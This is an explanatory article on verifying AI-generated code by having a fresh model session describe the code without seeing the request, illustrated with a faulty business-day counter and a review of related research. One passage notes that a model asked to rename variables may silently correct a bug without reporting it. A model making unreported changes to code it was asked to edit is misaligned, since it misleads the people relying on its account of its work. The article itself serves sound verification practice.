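# Checking AI-written code by having a fresh session explain it

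## What the check compares and where the idea comes from

Having a fresh session explain AI-written code is a way to check whether the code does what somebody asked for. A person asks a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants and coding tools, to write a program. They then paste the program into a new conversation, without the original request, and ask what it does. If the explanation matches the request, they count this as evidence that the model interpreted the request correctly and that the code is right. If they differ, the code needs a closer look. The check takes one extra question, and people who cannot read code can do it themselves because the last step is comparing two pieces of English.

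### From intent to description

The *intent* is what the person wants, including the parts that seemed too obvious to write down. The *request* is what the person actually tells the model, and the model turns it into code. A second session, the *explaining session*, writes a *blind description* of the code in English, without seeing the request. A *judge*, who may be the person or another model, then decides whether the blind description and the request mean the same thing.

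A session here is one continuous exchange with a model. Its context is all the text the model has to work from during that exchange, including standing instructions, earlier messages and attached files. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) stresses that the time between sessions makes no difference, because a new session has no memory of an earlier one whether a second or a year has passed. The explaining session can therefore run on the same model that wrote the code. It lacks the earlier conversation, but it has the same training and is prone to the same mistakes.

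### A function that counts Saturdays

Take an invented case. Somebody types: "Write a Python function that counts the business days between two dates, including both dates." The model returns this:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def business_days(start, end):
    count = 0
    for n in range((end - start).days + 1):
        day = start + timedelta(days=n)
        if day.weekday() >= 6:
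            continue
        count += 1
    return count
```

Python's `weekday()` method numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, so Saturday is 5. The condition `>= 6` therefore skips Sundays but lets Saturdays through. For Monday 1 June to Sunday 7 June 2026, the function returns 6 instead of 5, without crashing. Someone who tried it on just Monday to Friday would get the correct answer, 5, and might well stop testing.

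Suppose two sessions are now given the code to explain. One writes that the function "counts every day except Sunday" from the start date to the end date. Anyone who compares that with the request can see the problem with Saturdays, even without knowing Python. The other session writes that the function "counts business days" between the two dates. This matches the request almost word for word, so the faulty function passes. The second explanation describes the function's intended purpose, which is clear from its name, rather than what the code does.

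The check makes a *false acceptance* when it passes wrong code and a *false rejection* when it flags correct code. If the function had used the correct `>= 5`, a session might have accurately written "counts days whose weekday number is below 5", and a judge who did not know how Python numbers the days might still have rejected that description.

### Three ways to end up with the wrong program

The model could have written `>= 6` for two reasons, and the finished code would be the same either way. It may have misread the request. Many businesses open on Saturdays, and a model that took "business days" in that sense would write this line on purpose. Or it may have read the request correctly and made a coding slip by confusing the method it used with Python's similar `isoweekday()`, which runs from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. With `isoweekday()`, `>= 6` would be right.

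Another kind of failure starts with the request itself. Suppose somebody corrects the line to `>= 5`, but the person's office also closes on public holidays, which the person left out of the request. The function now meets the request but still gives the wrong count for Christmas week. This is an *underspecified request*, meaning that several programs with different behaviour would satisfy it, but the person wanted a particular one.

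Misreadings and slips make the code differ from the request, so an accurate blind description will differ from the request too. But when the request omits something the user wanted, the code and the description both fit the request, and the judge is right to report a match. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains the difficulty by treating the user's intent as a set of acceptable programs. Nobody can directly test whether a given program belongs to that set, because only the user knows the set and the user does not know the programming language. Studying the written request more closely will not help much either, because whatever separates it from the intent is probably missing from the text.

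### What a match is evidence of

The inference behind the check has two premises. Write sem(x) for the meaning of a text or a program, a notation that Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use for a related purpose. The person wants to know whether

sem(request) = sem(code)

and tries to get there from

sem(request) = sem(description) and sem(description) = sem(code).

The judge checks only whether the request and the description agree. The person trusts the explaining session to describe the code accurately. If it does, the logic of the check is sound. Min and colleagues note in a footnote that if a program fails its tests, a description with the same meaning as the program must differ from the specification the program came from. So when code that departs from its request still passes the check, either the description was vague or wrong, or the judge missed a difference.

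A description can also contain a *shared error*, a mistake that matches the one in the code and so hides it. If the session that wrote the code treated Saturday as day 6, and the explaining session does the same, the description will be "counts Monday to Friday" and the judge will find a match. Some evidence suggests that a model's agreement with itself is a poor guide to its reliability. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* tested 10 frontier models on 491 concepts and measured how consistently each model applied a concept between generating an output and evaluating it. On a set of clinical mistakes that physicians had validated, the more self-consistent models were more vulnerable. A correlation across ten models in medicine is weak support for any claim about code, but it is some reason not to treat agreement as a sign of safety.

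A match is only indirect evidence that the model understood the request, because the explaining session gets the code and nothing else from the session that wrote it. A model can understand the request perfectly and still fail the check by making a mistake in the code, or it can pass by reproducing a common function from its training data, whether or not it understood. A sound match supports the claim that the code does what the request says, and understanding is one possible explanation for that.

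Min and colleagues are more willing to talk about understanding, though mostly to say that models lack it. They had eleven code models, including GPT-4, write a program from a specification, describe that program, and write a new program from the description. When the meaning changed between steps, they took this to show that the model did not understand what the English and the code had in common. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote a correct program and described it correctly, but the program it then wrote from that description behaved differently. The models are long out of date, and the definition matters more here than the scores. A model counts as self-consistent if meaning survives every step after the first program, even if that program did not meet the original specification. A model that "consistently preserves the same error" therefore qualifies. Min and colleagues exclude such cases with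 a separate notion, strong self-consistency, which also requires the first program to be correct.

### From questionnaires to code

Survey researchers met this problem long before programmers did. A psychologist cannot easily judge a translation of her questionnaire into a language she does not read, but she can ask a second translator, who has not seen the original, to translate it back into English, and then compare the two English versions. This method is called back-translation. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes some early cases. In a survey in Laos, which the researcher Fink reported in 1963, nobody was competent to translate from English into Lao, so the questions were translated from English to Thai to Lao, then back to English by the same route. Some came back significantly changed. Fink then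 looked for faults in the other versions and also revised the English.

*Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970) brought the method to a wide audience. Ninety-four bilinguals at the University of Guam translated or back-translated six essays, and Brislin examined five criteria for deciding whether a translation is equivalent to its source. In the criterion that later users adopted most widely, people who know only the source language compare the original with the back-translation and write down every error that would change the meaning. They have the same role as the judge in the code check, who also never looks at the intermediate text.

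Brislin claimed only that two identical versions "suggest" an equivalent translation. Coulthard recounts three reservations, which also apply to code. First, both translators may follow the same faulty rule, such as pairing "amigo" with "friend" in each direction although the words are not equivalent. Likewise, two sessions may both wrongly number Saturday as 6. Second, a back-translator may make sense of a poor translation, just as a session may explain that a function "counts business days" when it does something else. Third, a translator may keep the grammar of the source language, which makes the text easy to translate back but useless to people who speak only the target language. The name `business_days` similarly carries English into the code. An explaining session can infer the function's purpose from the name, even though the name's meaning has no effect on how Python runs the function.

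For translations that had already passed the comparison, Brislin had a stricter test, which was whether somebody given the translated instructions could complete the task, in this case making a picture out of blue and green pieces of paper. For a program, the nearest equivalent is to run it on the first week of June and look at the number.

Coulthard, who has worked as a medical translator, thinks researchers should stop using back-translation. He argues that it detects a weak command of the language but does not measure quality, and that nobody has demonstrated the value it adds. In his own trial, two expert translators worked on a health questionnaire and discussed the difficulties. A back-translation of a preliminary draft revealed no problems that they had not discussed, and missed many that they had. The trial covered only one questionnaire, and Coulthard openly opposes the method. But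 the same concern applies to code, because a check that catches clumsy errors is less useful once the remaining errors are subtle.

Researchers in formal mathematics began translating formal statements back into English in 2022. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean are programs that check proofs mechanically, but somebody must first translate the theorem from English into the assistant's own language. The translated theorem resembles a *formal specification*, a machine-checkable statement of what a program must guarantee. With either, the proof can be valid even though the statement is not what anyone meant. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent turned a textbook theorem about matrices of any size *n* into seven separate theorems, for *n* from 1 to 7.

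In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), Wu, Jiang and colleagues had Codex, an early code model, translate 38 formal statements from Isabelle into English. It got 29 of them (76%) more or less right. It translated only 38 of 150 competition problems (about 25%) perfectly from English into Isabelle. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the material differed and the graders of the English assumed that a human reader would supply context and correct obvious mistakes, which a check cannot assume. Wu and colleagues wanted readable mathematics and more training data, and were not proposing a check.

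Others soon used the easier direction to test the harder one. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) treats a formalization as accurate if it translates back into something consistent with the original. It scores consistency by the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, which are numerical representations of their content. A low score may reflect an error in either translation. *Herald* (2024) reports that when a model translated a formal theorem into English without an English version of the underlying definitions, it often made one up. The same problem can arise when a fresh session explains code that calls functions it hasn't been shown.

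*FMC* (2025) built a back-translation and consistency check into its pipeline for competition problems. Meek and colleagues let the back-translator see only the Lean code and chose a judge from a different model family to avoid shared blind spots. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) requires a theorem to pass both back-translation and a direct inspection, in which a model sees the formal and informal statements together. In *claimcheck* (2026), Amster, Baker and colleagues apply the blind reading to program specifications as well as theorems.

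The idea appeared in code generation in 2023. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) used several consistency checks, one of which compared a program's documentation with a new description generated from its code. Min and colleagues built their chain of programs and descriptions the same year. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024) named a closely related idea. In a *round trip*, a model describes some code and then writes code again from the description. The trip can also start and end with a description. The aim was to evaluate models without handwritten benchmarks.

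A round trip that ends in code is practical to check because a computer can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the outputs. But neither program is compared with the request. An accurate description of the faulty business-day function, "counts every day except Sunday", leads to a new function that also counts Saturdays. The two programs give the same output for every pair of dates, so the round trip counts as a success.

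## Opening a session that knows only the code

The session that wrote the code still has the request in its context, so when asked to describe the code, it can reword the request without reading the code. Asking that session would be the quickest way to get a description, but the judge could end up comparing the request with a paraphrase of itself. For the faulty business-day function, the session could reply that it "counts business days, including both dates", and the judge would miss the error with Saturdays.

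A new session cannot use the original request to explain the code unless something reveals that request. This is true of any model, however capable, and is the main reason to start a new session. There is also evidence that models tend to judge work less harshly when the conversation presents it as their own, though it is less clear how much this matters for code.

### How models treat their own mistakes

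*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested models with the same wrong answer placed either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, a model ended its reply right after the inserted claim that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same error was in the user's message, it explained that the answer is 2.

Tsui calls this gap a blind spot and defines it as

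blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means that the model recovers equally well from errors in its own reply and in the user's message, and 100% means that it never recovers from errors in its own reply. The average across 14 open-source models was 64.5%, so they recovered from errors in their own replies roughly a third as often as from errors in the user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct it.

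Those 14 models answer without first reasoning at length. Reasoning models, which do, had a small blind spot or none. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer on 88.9% of one set of maths problems when the error was the user's, and on 91.6% when it was in the model's own reply. The leading coding models of 2026 are reasoning models, so 64.5% is a poor guide to them. Another limitation is that Tsui tested maths, logic and factual questions rather than code.

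Tsui had planted the errors discussed so far. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as somebody else's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, up from none. If code is like maths in this respect, a fresh session of the same model will miss most of the errors that the first session missed.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models judged their own code more accurately in a new conversation than in the one where they wrote it. The models wrote patches for issues from real software projects and rated each patch's correctness from 0 to 10. They gave the rating in the same reply as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the user's message contained the patch. The experiment measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly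 chosen patch that passes its tests gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that fails. Random ratings would score 0.5. The models scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Staying in the original conversation mostly inflated the ratings of wrong patches.

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model outright that it had written the patch made little difference, but the patch's position in the conversation mattered. The user therefore doesn't need to disguise the code as a colleague's, as long as it goes into the first message of a new conversation. More reasoning did not reliably remove the bias. This is in some tension with Tsui's result, although rating a finished patch and recovering from an error midway are different tasks. Neither experiment tested describing a patch, which is a third task.

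### What Song's reviewers found

Song's *Cross-Context Review* experiment of March 2026 is closer to this step of the check, because some of its reviewers received exactly what an explaining session receives. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, consisting of ten Python functions or classes (including a business-day calculator), ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all: a factual error, an internal contradiction, a problem that would appear in real use, something a reader could misunderstand, and an omission. It then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

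Song scored the reviews by F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error. Recall is the share of planted errors that the review reports. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a review reports four problems in a piece with five planted errors, and two of the four match. Precision is 50%, recall is 40%, and F1 is about 44%. A reviewer cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by reporting only one safe finding.

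| Where the review took place and what the reviewer saw | F1 as first reported | F1 after Song's audit |
|---|---|---|
| New session, the work alone | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| New session, the work and the original request | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 21.7% |

The lead that the first column shows for the new session with the work alone depends partly on a run that was later dropped. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, rechecked the records of the three same-session runs. In one of them, the text of 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced those findings and dropped the run. The new session's lead over a single same-session review then shrank to 1.5 points, which is not statistically significant. Only the second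 same-session review remains significantly worse. Most of the original lead came from the first run, where the new session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. The experiment therefore supports taking a second look in a new session, but it does not establish that a new session finds more than a single look in the old session does.

The new session did better on code than on the other material, with an F1 of 40.7% (precision 46.9%, recall 36.7%) against 24.5% for tutorials and 20.7% for scripts. It still missed nearly two thirds of the errors planted in code. Across all the material, it caught 48% of factual errors but only 19% of missing functions. A reviewer who has never seen the request may well not notice that part of what was asked for is missing. In the code check, the judge has the request and can notice the gap if the description is complete.

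Song also asked whether reviewers do better without the request, this time using GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. Withholding it left GPT-5.4's overall F1 almost unchanged (32.3% with the request, 32.1% without) and raised the Gemini models' scores by 2.2 and 3.0 points, differences that Song did not test for significance. On code, however, GPT-5.4 fell from 37.2% to 29.8%. Knowing the request may well help a reviewer whose job is to find errors. The explaining session has a different job. Its description is useful to the judge only if it comes from the code, so the request has to stay out even if a bug-hunter would benefit from it. (In *claimcheck*, Amster and colleagues also ran a version in which the describer sees the requirement.)

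The absolute figures need caution. One model wrote everything, and planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. The program that matched findings to errors could credit a finding that pointed to the right line but gave the wrong explanation. It also counted genuine defects that nobody had planted as false alarms. In the first run, 20 of the 30 new-session reviews came back in English, while the program looked for Korean keywords. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, repeated the new-session reviews with Korean prompts and a matching program better suited to Korean grammar. F1 rose from 28.6% to 37.6%, and recall from 27% to 52.9%. Song attributes the rise in F1 to the matching program. These figures cannot be used to estimate how many bugs a blind description would expose, because they depend so much on the scoring and because Song's reviewers were looking for errors,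 while an explaining session only reports behaviour.

The same follow-up gives a reason to keep the new session short. Song let reviewers ask questions about the work, read the answers and review again. The reviewers found a few more planted errors, but false alarms rose by 62% and F1 fell to 30.3%. In pilot tests, some reviewers began to criticise the answers instead of the work. Discussing the code with an explaining session carries a similar risk, and the person's questions may also reveal to the session what the code was for.

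A new session of the same model may miss the same errors. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the share of planted errors caught by either review that both caught. Two new sessions of Claude overlapped by 52.2%, and a new session overlapped with a same-session review by 59.9%, so the fresh start did not visibly change which errors Claude found. A new Claude session and GPT-5.4 overlapped by 46.1%. In the first run, one review by each model, both without the request, together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Even so, anyone worried about shared errors has some reason to use another company's model for the new session.

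### What can carry the request into the new session

A fresh session may know more than the code, even if the user pastes nothing else into an empty chat window. Some assistants carry notes about the user from one conversation to the next. Coding tools often load a project instruction file before the user types anything, and they can open other files. Song ran the GPT-5.4 reviews through a tool that could read files in its working directory, and kept no record of which directory that was. None of the findings mentioned the files with the answers, but Song concedes that this does not rule out access. Opening a coding tool in the project folder creates the same problem, because a planning document there may contain the request.

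The code and the files around it can also repeat the request. The table shows how this might happen with the business-day function.

| What carries the request | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | `# skip weekends` above the faulty line | Delete them |
| Docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function) | "Count business days, including both dates." | Delete them |
| Names | `business_days` | Usually replace them in short functions |
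| File paths | `payroll/business_days.py` | Paste the code without its path |
| Tests | `test_saturday_is_skipped` | Leave them out and run them separately |
| Commit messages (notes saved with each change) | "Add business-day counter for payroll" | Leave them out |
| Project instruction files | "Our working week is Monday to Friday." | Work in an empty folder |
| Saved memory and earlier chats | A note that the user is building a payroll tool | Switch memory off |

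Comments are the easiest thing to remove, because they don't affect how the function runs and aren't needed to describe its behaviour. In AI-written code, the session that wrote the function usually wrote the comments too, while it could see the request. A comment such as `# skip weekends` records what the line was meant to do, and an explaining session may repeat it without checking the number in the code below it.

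*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), a study of program repair, offers some indirect evidence that models give weight to comments. It gave repair models comments generated from the faulty code. The models did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse, because the comments reinforced the faulty behaviour. Those comments at least described what the code did. The danger in the code check is that comments derived from the request will describe what the code should have done instead.

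Text that is part of the code's behaviour has to stay, even if it gives away the purpose. Examples are a message that the function displays, such as "Weekend dates are not allowed", and the column headings that a program looks up in a spreadsheet. The code of any helper functions has to be included too, so that the session does not invent their contents.

### With names or without them

Names are harder to deal with than comments, because they also help a reader make sense of the code. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured how much they help by asking four models to summarise Python classes, which bundle related functions together, before and after replacing the names. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one class as a game of Minesweeper. After the names were replaced, it described updates to a grid and increments to neighbouring cells, line by line, and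 never mentioned a game.

GPT-4o also served as the judge, scoring each summary against a reference. The score for its own class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 when the names were removed. DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7, and the other two models were in between. Scores for summaries of programming competition solutions hardly changed. GPT-4o's fell from 73.4 to 70.1, no model lost more than 6 points, and one gained slightly. Variable names in those solutions are typically about two characters long, so there was little to remove, and a familiar algorithm is often recognisable from its structure.

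These scores measure how well a summary captures a program's purpose, so they may not be a good reason to keep the names in the code check. In a benchmark of reference programs, a guess based on the name will usually be right. In the code check, the person already knows the purpose and wants to find out whether the program achieves it. A line-by-line account that scored badly with GPT-4o could expose a wrong number, as long as the judge can follow it.

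Names can also stop a model from working out what code does. Le and colleagues changed the inputs to known programs and asked models to predict the new outputs. On competition programs, GPT-4o gave the output for the old input 13 times with the original names, 5 times with confusing strings of similar characters in their place, and twice with misleading names. It seems familiar names sometimes led the model to recall an answer.

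Removing names can even improve recognition. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether pieces of real Java code implemented particular algorithms, such as bubble sort. When the researchers replaced the names with random ones, precision rose by 5 points for GPT-4o mini, 12 for Llama 3.1 and 17 for Mixtral, and F1 rose for all three. They suggest this was because the models could no longer mistake a method for bubble sort just because it was called "sort". That mistake closely resembles the false acceptance of `business_days`.

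Misleading names do more harm than meaningless ones, at least to small models. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do*, asked models to predict the exact output of 20 short functions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B, the next best, scored 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. The weaker models got so little right that their results are hard to interpret. A bug can make a good name misleading, as when a function called `business_days` fails to skip Saturdays.

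All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and evidence on newer ones is thin. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 readable JavaScript with deliberately wrong names, and the model overrode them every time. In one case it inferred from the signs in the formulas that the names meant the opposite of what the code did. But these were a few single runs, and the names were flatly wrong, whereas `business_days` is only slightly wrong and nothing in the function obviously contradicts it. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) still reports that models often rely on names and common idioms instead of reasoning about what the code does.

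The case for removing names is fairly strong for a short, self-contained function, because the model loses little information and can no longer copy the purpose from the name. With a large class, the model loses more, and its description may run to pages of narration that no judge could compare with a two-line request. In that case, it makes sense to get two descriptions from separate sessions, one with the names to explain what the parts are for and one without them to check the details. Reviewers can then examine the code wherever the two descriptions disagree about what the program does.

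The choice of replacement names also matters, because they should remove the hint about purpose without making the code hard to read. When Le and colleagues used plain labels such as `var1` and `method1`, DeepSeek V3 predicted the output of complex classes correctly 85.5% of the time, down from 90.0% with the original names. With names made of characters that look alike, its accuracy fell to 69.3%.

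### The business-day function without its names

With new names, the faulty function looks like this:

```python
from datetime import timedelta

def function1(date1, date2):
    total = 0
    for n in range((date2 - date1).days + 1):
        date3 = date1 + timedelta(days=n)
        if date3.weekday() >= 6:
            continue
        total += 1
    return total
```

Python's own names, such as `weekday` and `timedelta`, have to stay or the function will not run. The labels `date1` and `date2` show what kind of values go in, but the session could work that out anyway. The phrase "business days" has been removed, so a session that uses it must have inferred it from the code's structure. A loop that skips some days of the week is a common way to count business days, and a session may recognise the pattern without checking the number. Stripping the names removes one cause of false acceptance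 but not this one. The wording of the person's question also affects whether the description mentions the Saturdays.

When the session sees the code without its original names, the more likely failure is an accurate description that the judge cannot interpret, such as "adds 1 to the total unless the weekday number is 6 or more". If the names are left in, the session is more likely to describe the wrong function fluently, which is worse because nobody has a reason to ask further.

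Renaming can change the logic if a model does it. A programmer can use an editor's rename command, which changes each name wherever it occurs and leaves the logic alone. Someone who cannot code will probably ask a model, which may also correct `>= 6` to `>= 5` without reporting the change. The explaining session would then accurately describe the corrected function, while the person went on using the faulty one. Running both versions on the same few pairs of dates, including at least one Saturday, would reveal the change.

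## Getting a description that keeps the errors in

An explaining session can still mistake the business-day function for the usual loop that skips weekends, even with the names removed. The check fails at this step mainly when the model describes the usual program that the code resembles, which leaves the error out of the description.

A description can be true but too vague to reveal the error. For example, "Counts certain days between two dates" describes both the faulty function and the correct one, so the judge can't tell from it that the code is wrong.

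### How often a changed line shows up

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this directly in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*. They took working Python programs and changed each in one place so that it behaved differently. They then gave a model in a fresh session the instruction "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." The researchers compared its explanations of the original and the changed program, and counted a success if they could tell from the two texts what had changed.

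On 150 changes to 50 human-written programs, GPT-4 succeeded 49.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 85.3%. GPT-5.2 did best when the change was to a value, such as a number in a condition (92%), and worst when a statement was missing, moved or duplicated (76%). The business-day function has a wrong value, so a recent model has a good chance of reporting it. Still, GPT-5.2 missed about one change in seven, and the programs were short, mostly single functions.

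Some explanations described the original program. After Khatib and colleagues deleted a line that moves an index forward in merge sort, a standard sorting method, GPT-4 still wrote that the index moves forward. In another program, they made a function print the contents of each customer's shopping cart but left the label "Wallet: " in place, and GPT-4 reported that the function printed wallet balances. Other explanations were accurate but omitted the relevant part. One function stopped returning its result, and GPT-4 had not mentioned the returned value in either explanation.

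GPT-4 did much worse on longer programs. On a separate set of 12 programs, its success rate fell from 76.5% for single functions to 33.3% for single classes and 17.3% for programs that run several tasks at once. Khatib and colleagues did not repeat this part with GPT-5.2, so it is unclear how much of the drop remains. The drop is a reason to ask about one function at a time, with its helper functions included.

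These rates probably overstate how well the check works, because the researchers knew that something had changed and had an explanation of the correct program to compare with, while the judge has only the request. But in more than 48% of its successes, GPT-5.2 used words such as "bug" or "will crash", which even an inattentive judge would notice.

### Bugs that vanish on the way through English

If an error tends to disappear when a model describes code, then writing new code from the description might repair the program. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, using 164 short Java methods, each with one inserted bug. GPT-4 described each method in English without being told that it had a bug. It then wrote new versions from the description and the original method's signature, which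 gives its name and inputs. For 97 of the 164 methods, at least one new version was correct.

GPT-4 had ten attempts at each bug because it wrote five descriptions and two new methods from each description. (The set-up is described as five methods per description, or 25 attempts, but the results count ten.) A person running the check usually gets one description, so the 59% figure (97 out of 164) overstates how often a single description would leave out the bug.

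At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so ten attempts are not much better than one. At that setting, GPT-4o mini produced a version that passed the tests for 57 of the 164 bugs (35%), compared with 90 at its best setting.

Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues attribute the repairs to "regression toward the mean", which in statistics is the tendency of an extreme measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. A language model produces text that is probable given its training data, and earlier research found that the common patterns in large collections of code are mostly free of bugs. A bug is a departure from the common pattern. Each translation, from code to English or from English to code, gives the model a chance to replace the unusual version with the usual one. In the business-day function, the model would replace `>= 6` with the far more common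 `>= 5`.

The results fit this hypothesis but don't establish it. Textbook problems such as the greatest common divisor were among those the models repaired most often. On bugs from real Java projects, GPT-4 produced a version that passed the tests for only 17 of 130 in one collection and 7 of 89 in another. This may be because real projects have fewer familiar patterns for the model to rely on, but the rewriting model also lacked the surrounding code, which would have made any rewrite harder.

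In one example, the error disappeared in the first translation, from code to description. A method for finding the largest prime factor had a fault in the condition that decides which number to keep. StarCoderBase, an open model, wrote that the method "returns the largest prime factor of the number passed in". A judge comparing that description with the request would have accepted it. The method was named `largest_prime_factor`, so the model could have written the description from the name alone.

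*Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) compared different ways of asking for the description. Eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Scout, summarised 164 Python functions with inserted bugs. Each model then wrote a new function in a fresh session, using its summary and the original function's name. The models also attempted 500 programming tasks, and each model's own failed solutions went through the same process. Each model had one attempt per function. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

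| What the prompt said | Inserted bugs repaired | Own failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the code | 26–45% | 1–6% |
| Summarise it in one sentence | 23–41% | 2–8% |
| Infer what the code should do | 31–48% | 0–4% |
| The code has at least one bug | 52–65% | 2–10% |
| The code may have bugs, so work around them | 34–57% | 1–8% |
| Repair the code directly, without a summary | 42–61% | 2–11% |

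With the neutral prompt, GPT-4o mini repaired 37% of the inserted bugs, close to its 35% in Java at temperature 0. The two results aren't fully independent, because both sets of functions come from the same original problems. Still, they suggest that when models of that generation were asked for an ordinary summary, they left out the inserted bug about a third of the time.

### What the repair rates mean for the check

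A repaired function doesn't show where the bug was lost. The summary may have described the faulty code as behaving correctly, in which case the check would have passed that code. Or the summary may have been too vague to mention the faulty part, so the rewriting model filled in the correct behaviour based on the function's name and the way the model usually writes such code. The check would probably have passed the faulty code in that case too, because a vague summary doesn't contradict the request.

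But the summary may also have reported the bug, and the rewriting model may then have corrected it. In that case the check would have worked, because the judge would have read about the bug. This probably happened most often when the prompt said there was a bug, so the rise to between 52% and 65% isn't evidence that such a prompt makes the description leave errors out. It may well make the description more likely to include them.

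The failures also can't be counted as descriptions that kept the error. When a model repaired 45% of the bugs, the other 55% of its new functions failed their tests, but some may have failed because of a new mistake. Twist and Zhang scored the final functions, not the summaries, so their figures don't give an upper or lower limit on false acceptances.

The low repair rates for the models' own failures are discouraging for program repair, but not necessarily for checking code. Qwen2.5-Coder had the highest rate, repairing 12 of its 111 failures directly and 11 through a summary. Twist and Zhang suggest that the summary often comes from the same misunderstanding that caused the failure. However, the summarising session never saw the task, so it could only have picked up a misreading of the task from the code. An accurate description should reproduce that misreading. If a model treats "business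 days" as Monday to Saturday and writes a tidy function for those six days, the code contains no broken pattern for the explaining session to correct.

The check has to catch a model's own errors, so these cases are closer to its real use than the inserted bugs are. The low rates could mean that the descriptions kept the errors in, but they could also mean that the descriptions repeated a slip in the code, or that the rewriting models failed a hard task a second time. Vagueness may matter here, because one-sentence summaries did better than neutral ones for seven of the eight models and equally well for the other, perhaps because a short summary leaves the rewriting model free to attempt the task afresh.

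### Asking for behaviour instead of purpose

Asking "What is this code for?" invites the session to guess what the writer intended, and the guess will usually be the correct program. Two of Twist and Zhang's prompts would be particularly unsuitable for the check because they ask for a description of better code than the model was given. One told the model to "infer expected functionality". The other warned of possible bugs and asked the model to "work around this when writing the summary".

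A blind description should instead cover what goes in, what comes out and what happens in between. A prompt along these lines would suit the business-day function:

> Describe what this code does when it runs, not what it seems meant to do. Say what inputs it takes and what it returns. For each condition, say in everyday words which cases it lets through and which it excludes. Say what happens with equal, reversed, empty or missing inputs. List any errors it raises and anything it changes outside itself, such as files. After each statement, give the line number it is based on. If something depends on code you cannot see, say so. Do not correct anything.

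The instruction to use everyday words lets the judge compare "excludes Sundays and includes Saturdays" with the request without knowing how Python numbers the days of the week.

| What to ask about | What an accurate answer says about the business-day function |
|---|---|
| Inputs | It takes two dates. |
| Output | It returns a whole number. |
| Conditions | It counts Monday to Saturday and leaves out Sunday. |
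| Boundaries | It includes both dates. If they are the same, it returns 1, or 0 on a Sunday. |
| Errors | It returns 0 if the second date is earlier, without a warning. |
| Side effects | It changes nothing outside itself. |

Besides finding the Saturdays, the description can raise cases the person may never have thought about. The row on errors covers reversed dates, for which the person may prefer an error message to a silent 0. The drawback is that the judge has more to read, because most of these details have no counterpart in a one-line request.

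*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list for patches, which are changes to existing software. Its system withholds the original bug report and has a model work out from the patch what problem it addresses. The description has to cover the affected behaviour, the conditions in which it occurs, what happens before and after the change, and how much of the program the change affects. The system also uses a record of how the coding agent explored the project. If an intention in that record conflicts with the finished patch, the description has to follow the patch. The same rule is useful for comments and messages that have to stay in the code.

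Asking for line numbers makes it harder for the session to describe a standard program from memory, because each statement needs support in the code. The closest evidence comes from *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026), which tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could tell if two patches would produce the same test results. The model could read the project but not run it. Its accuracy on 170 difficult pairs rose from 78.2% to 88.8% when it had to fill in a template with explicit premises, a trace of each test and evidence for each claim. With the template, it also took about 2.8 times as many steps.

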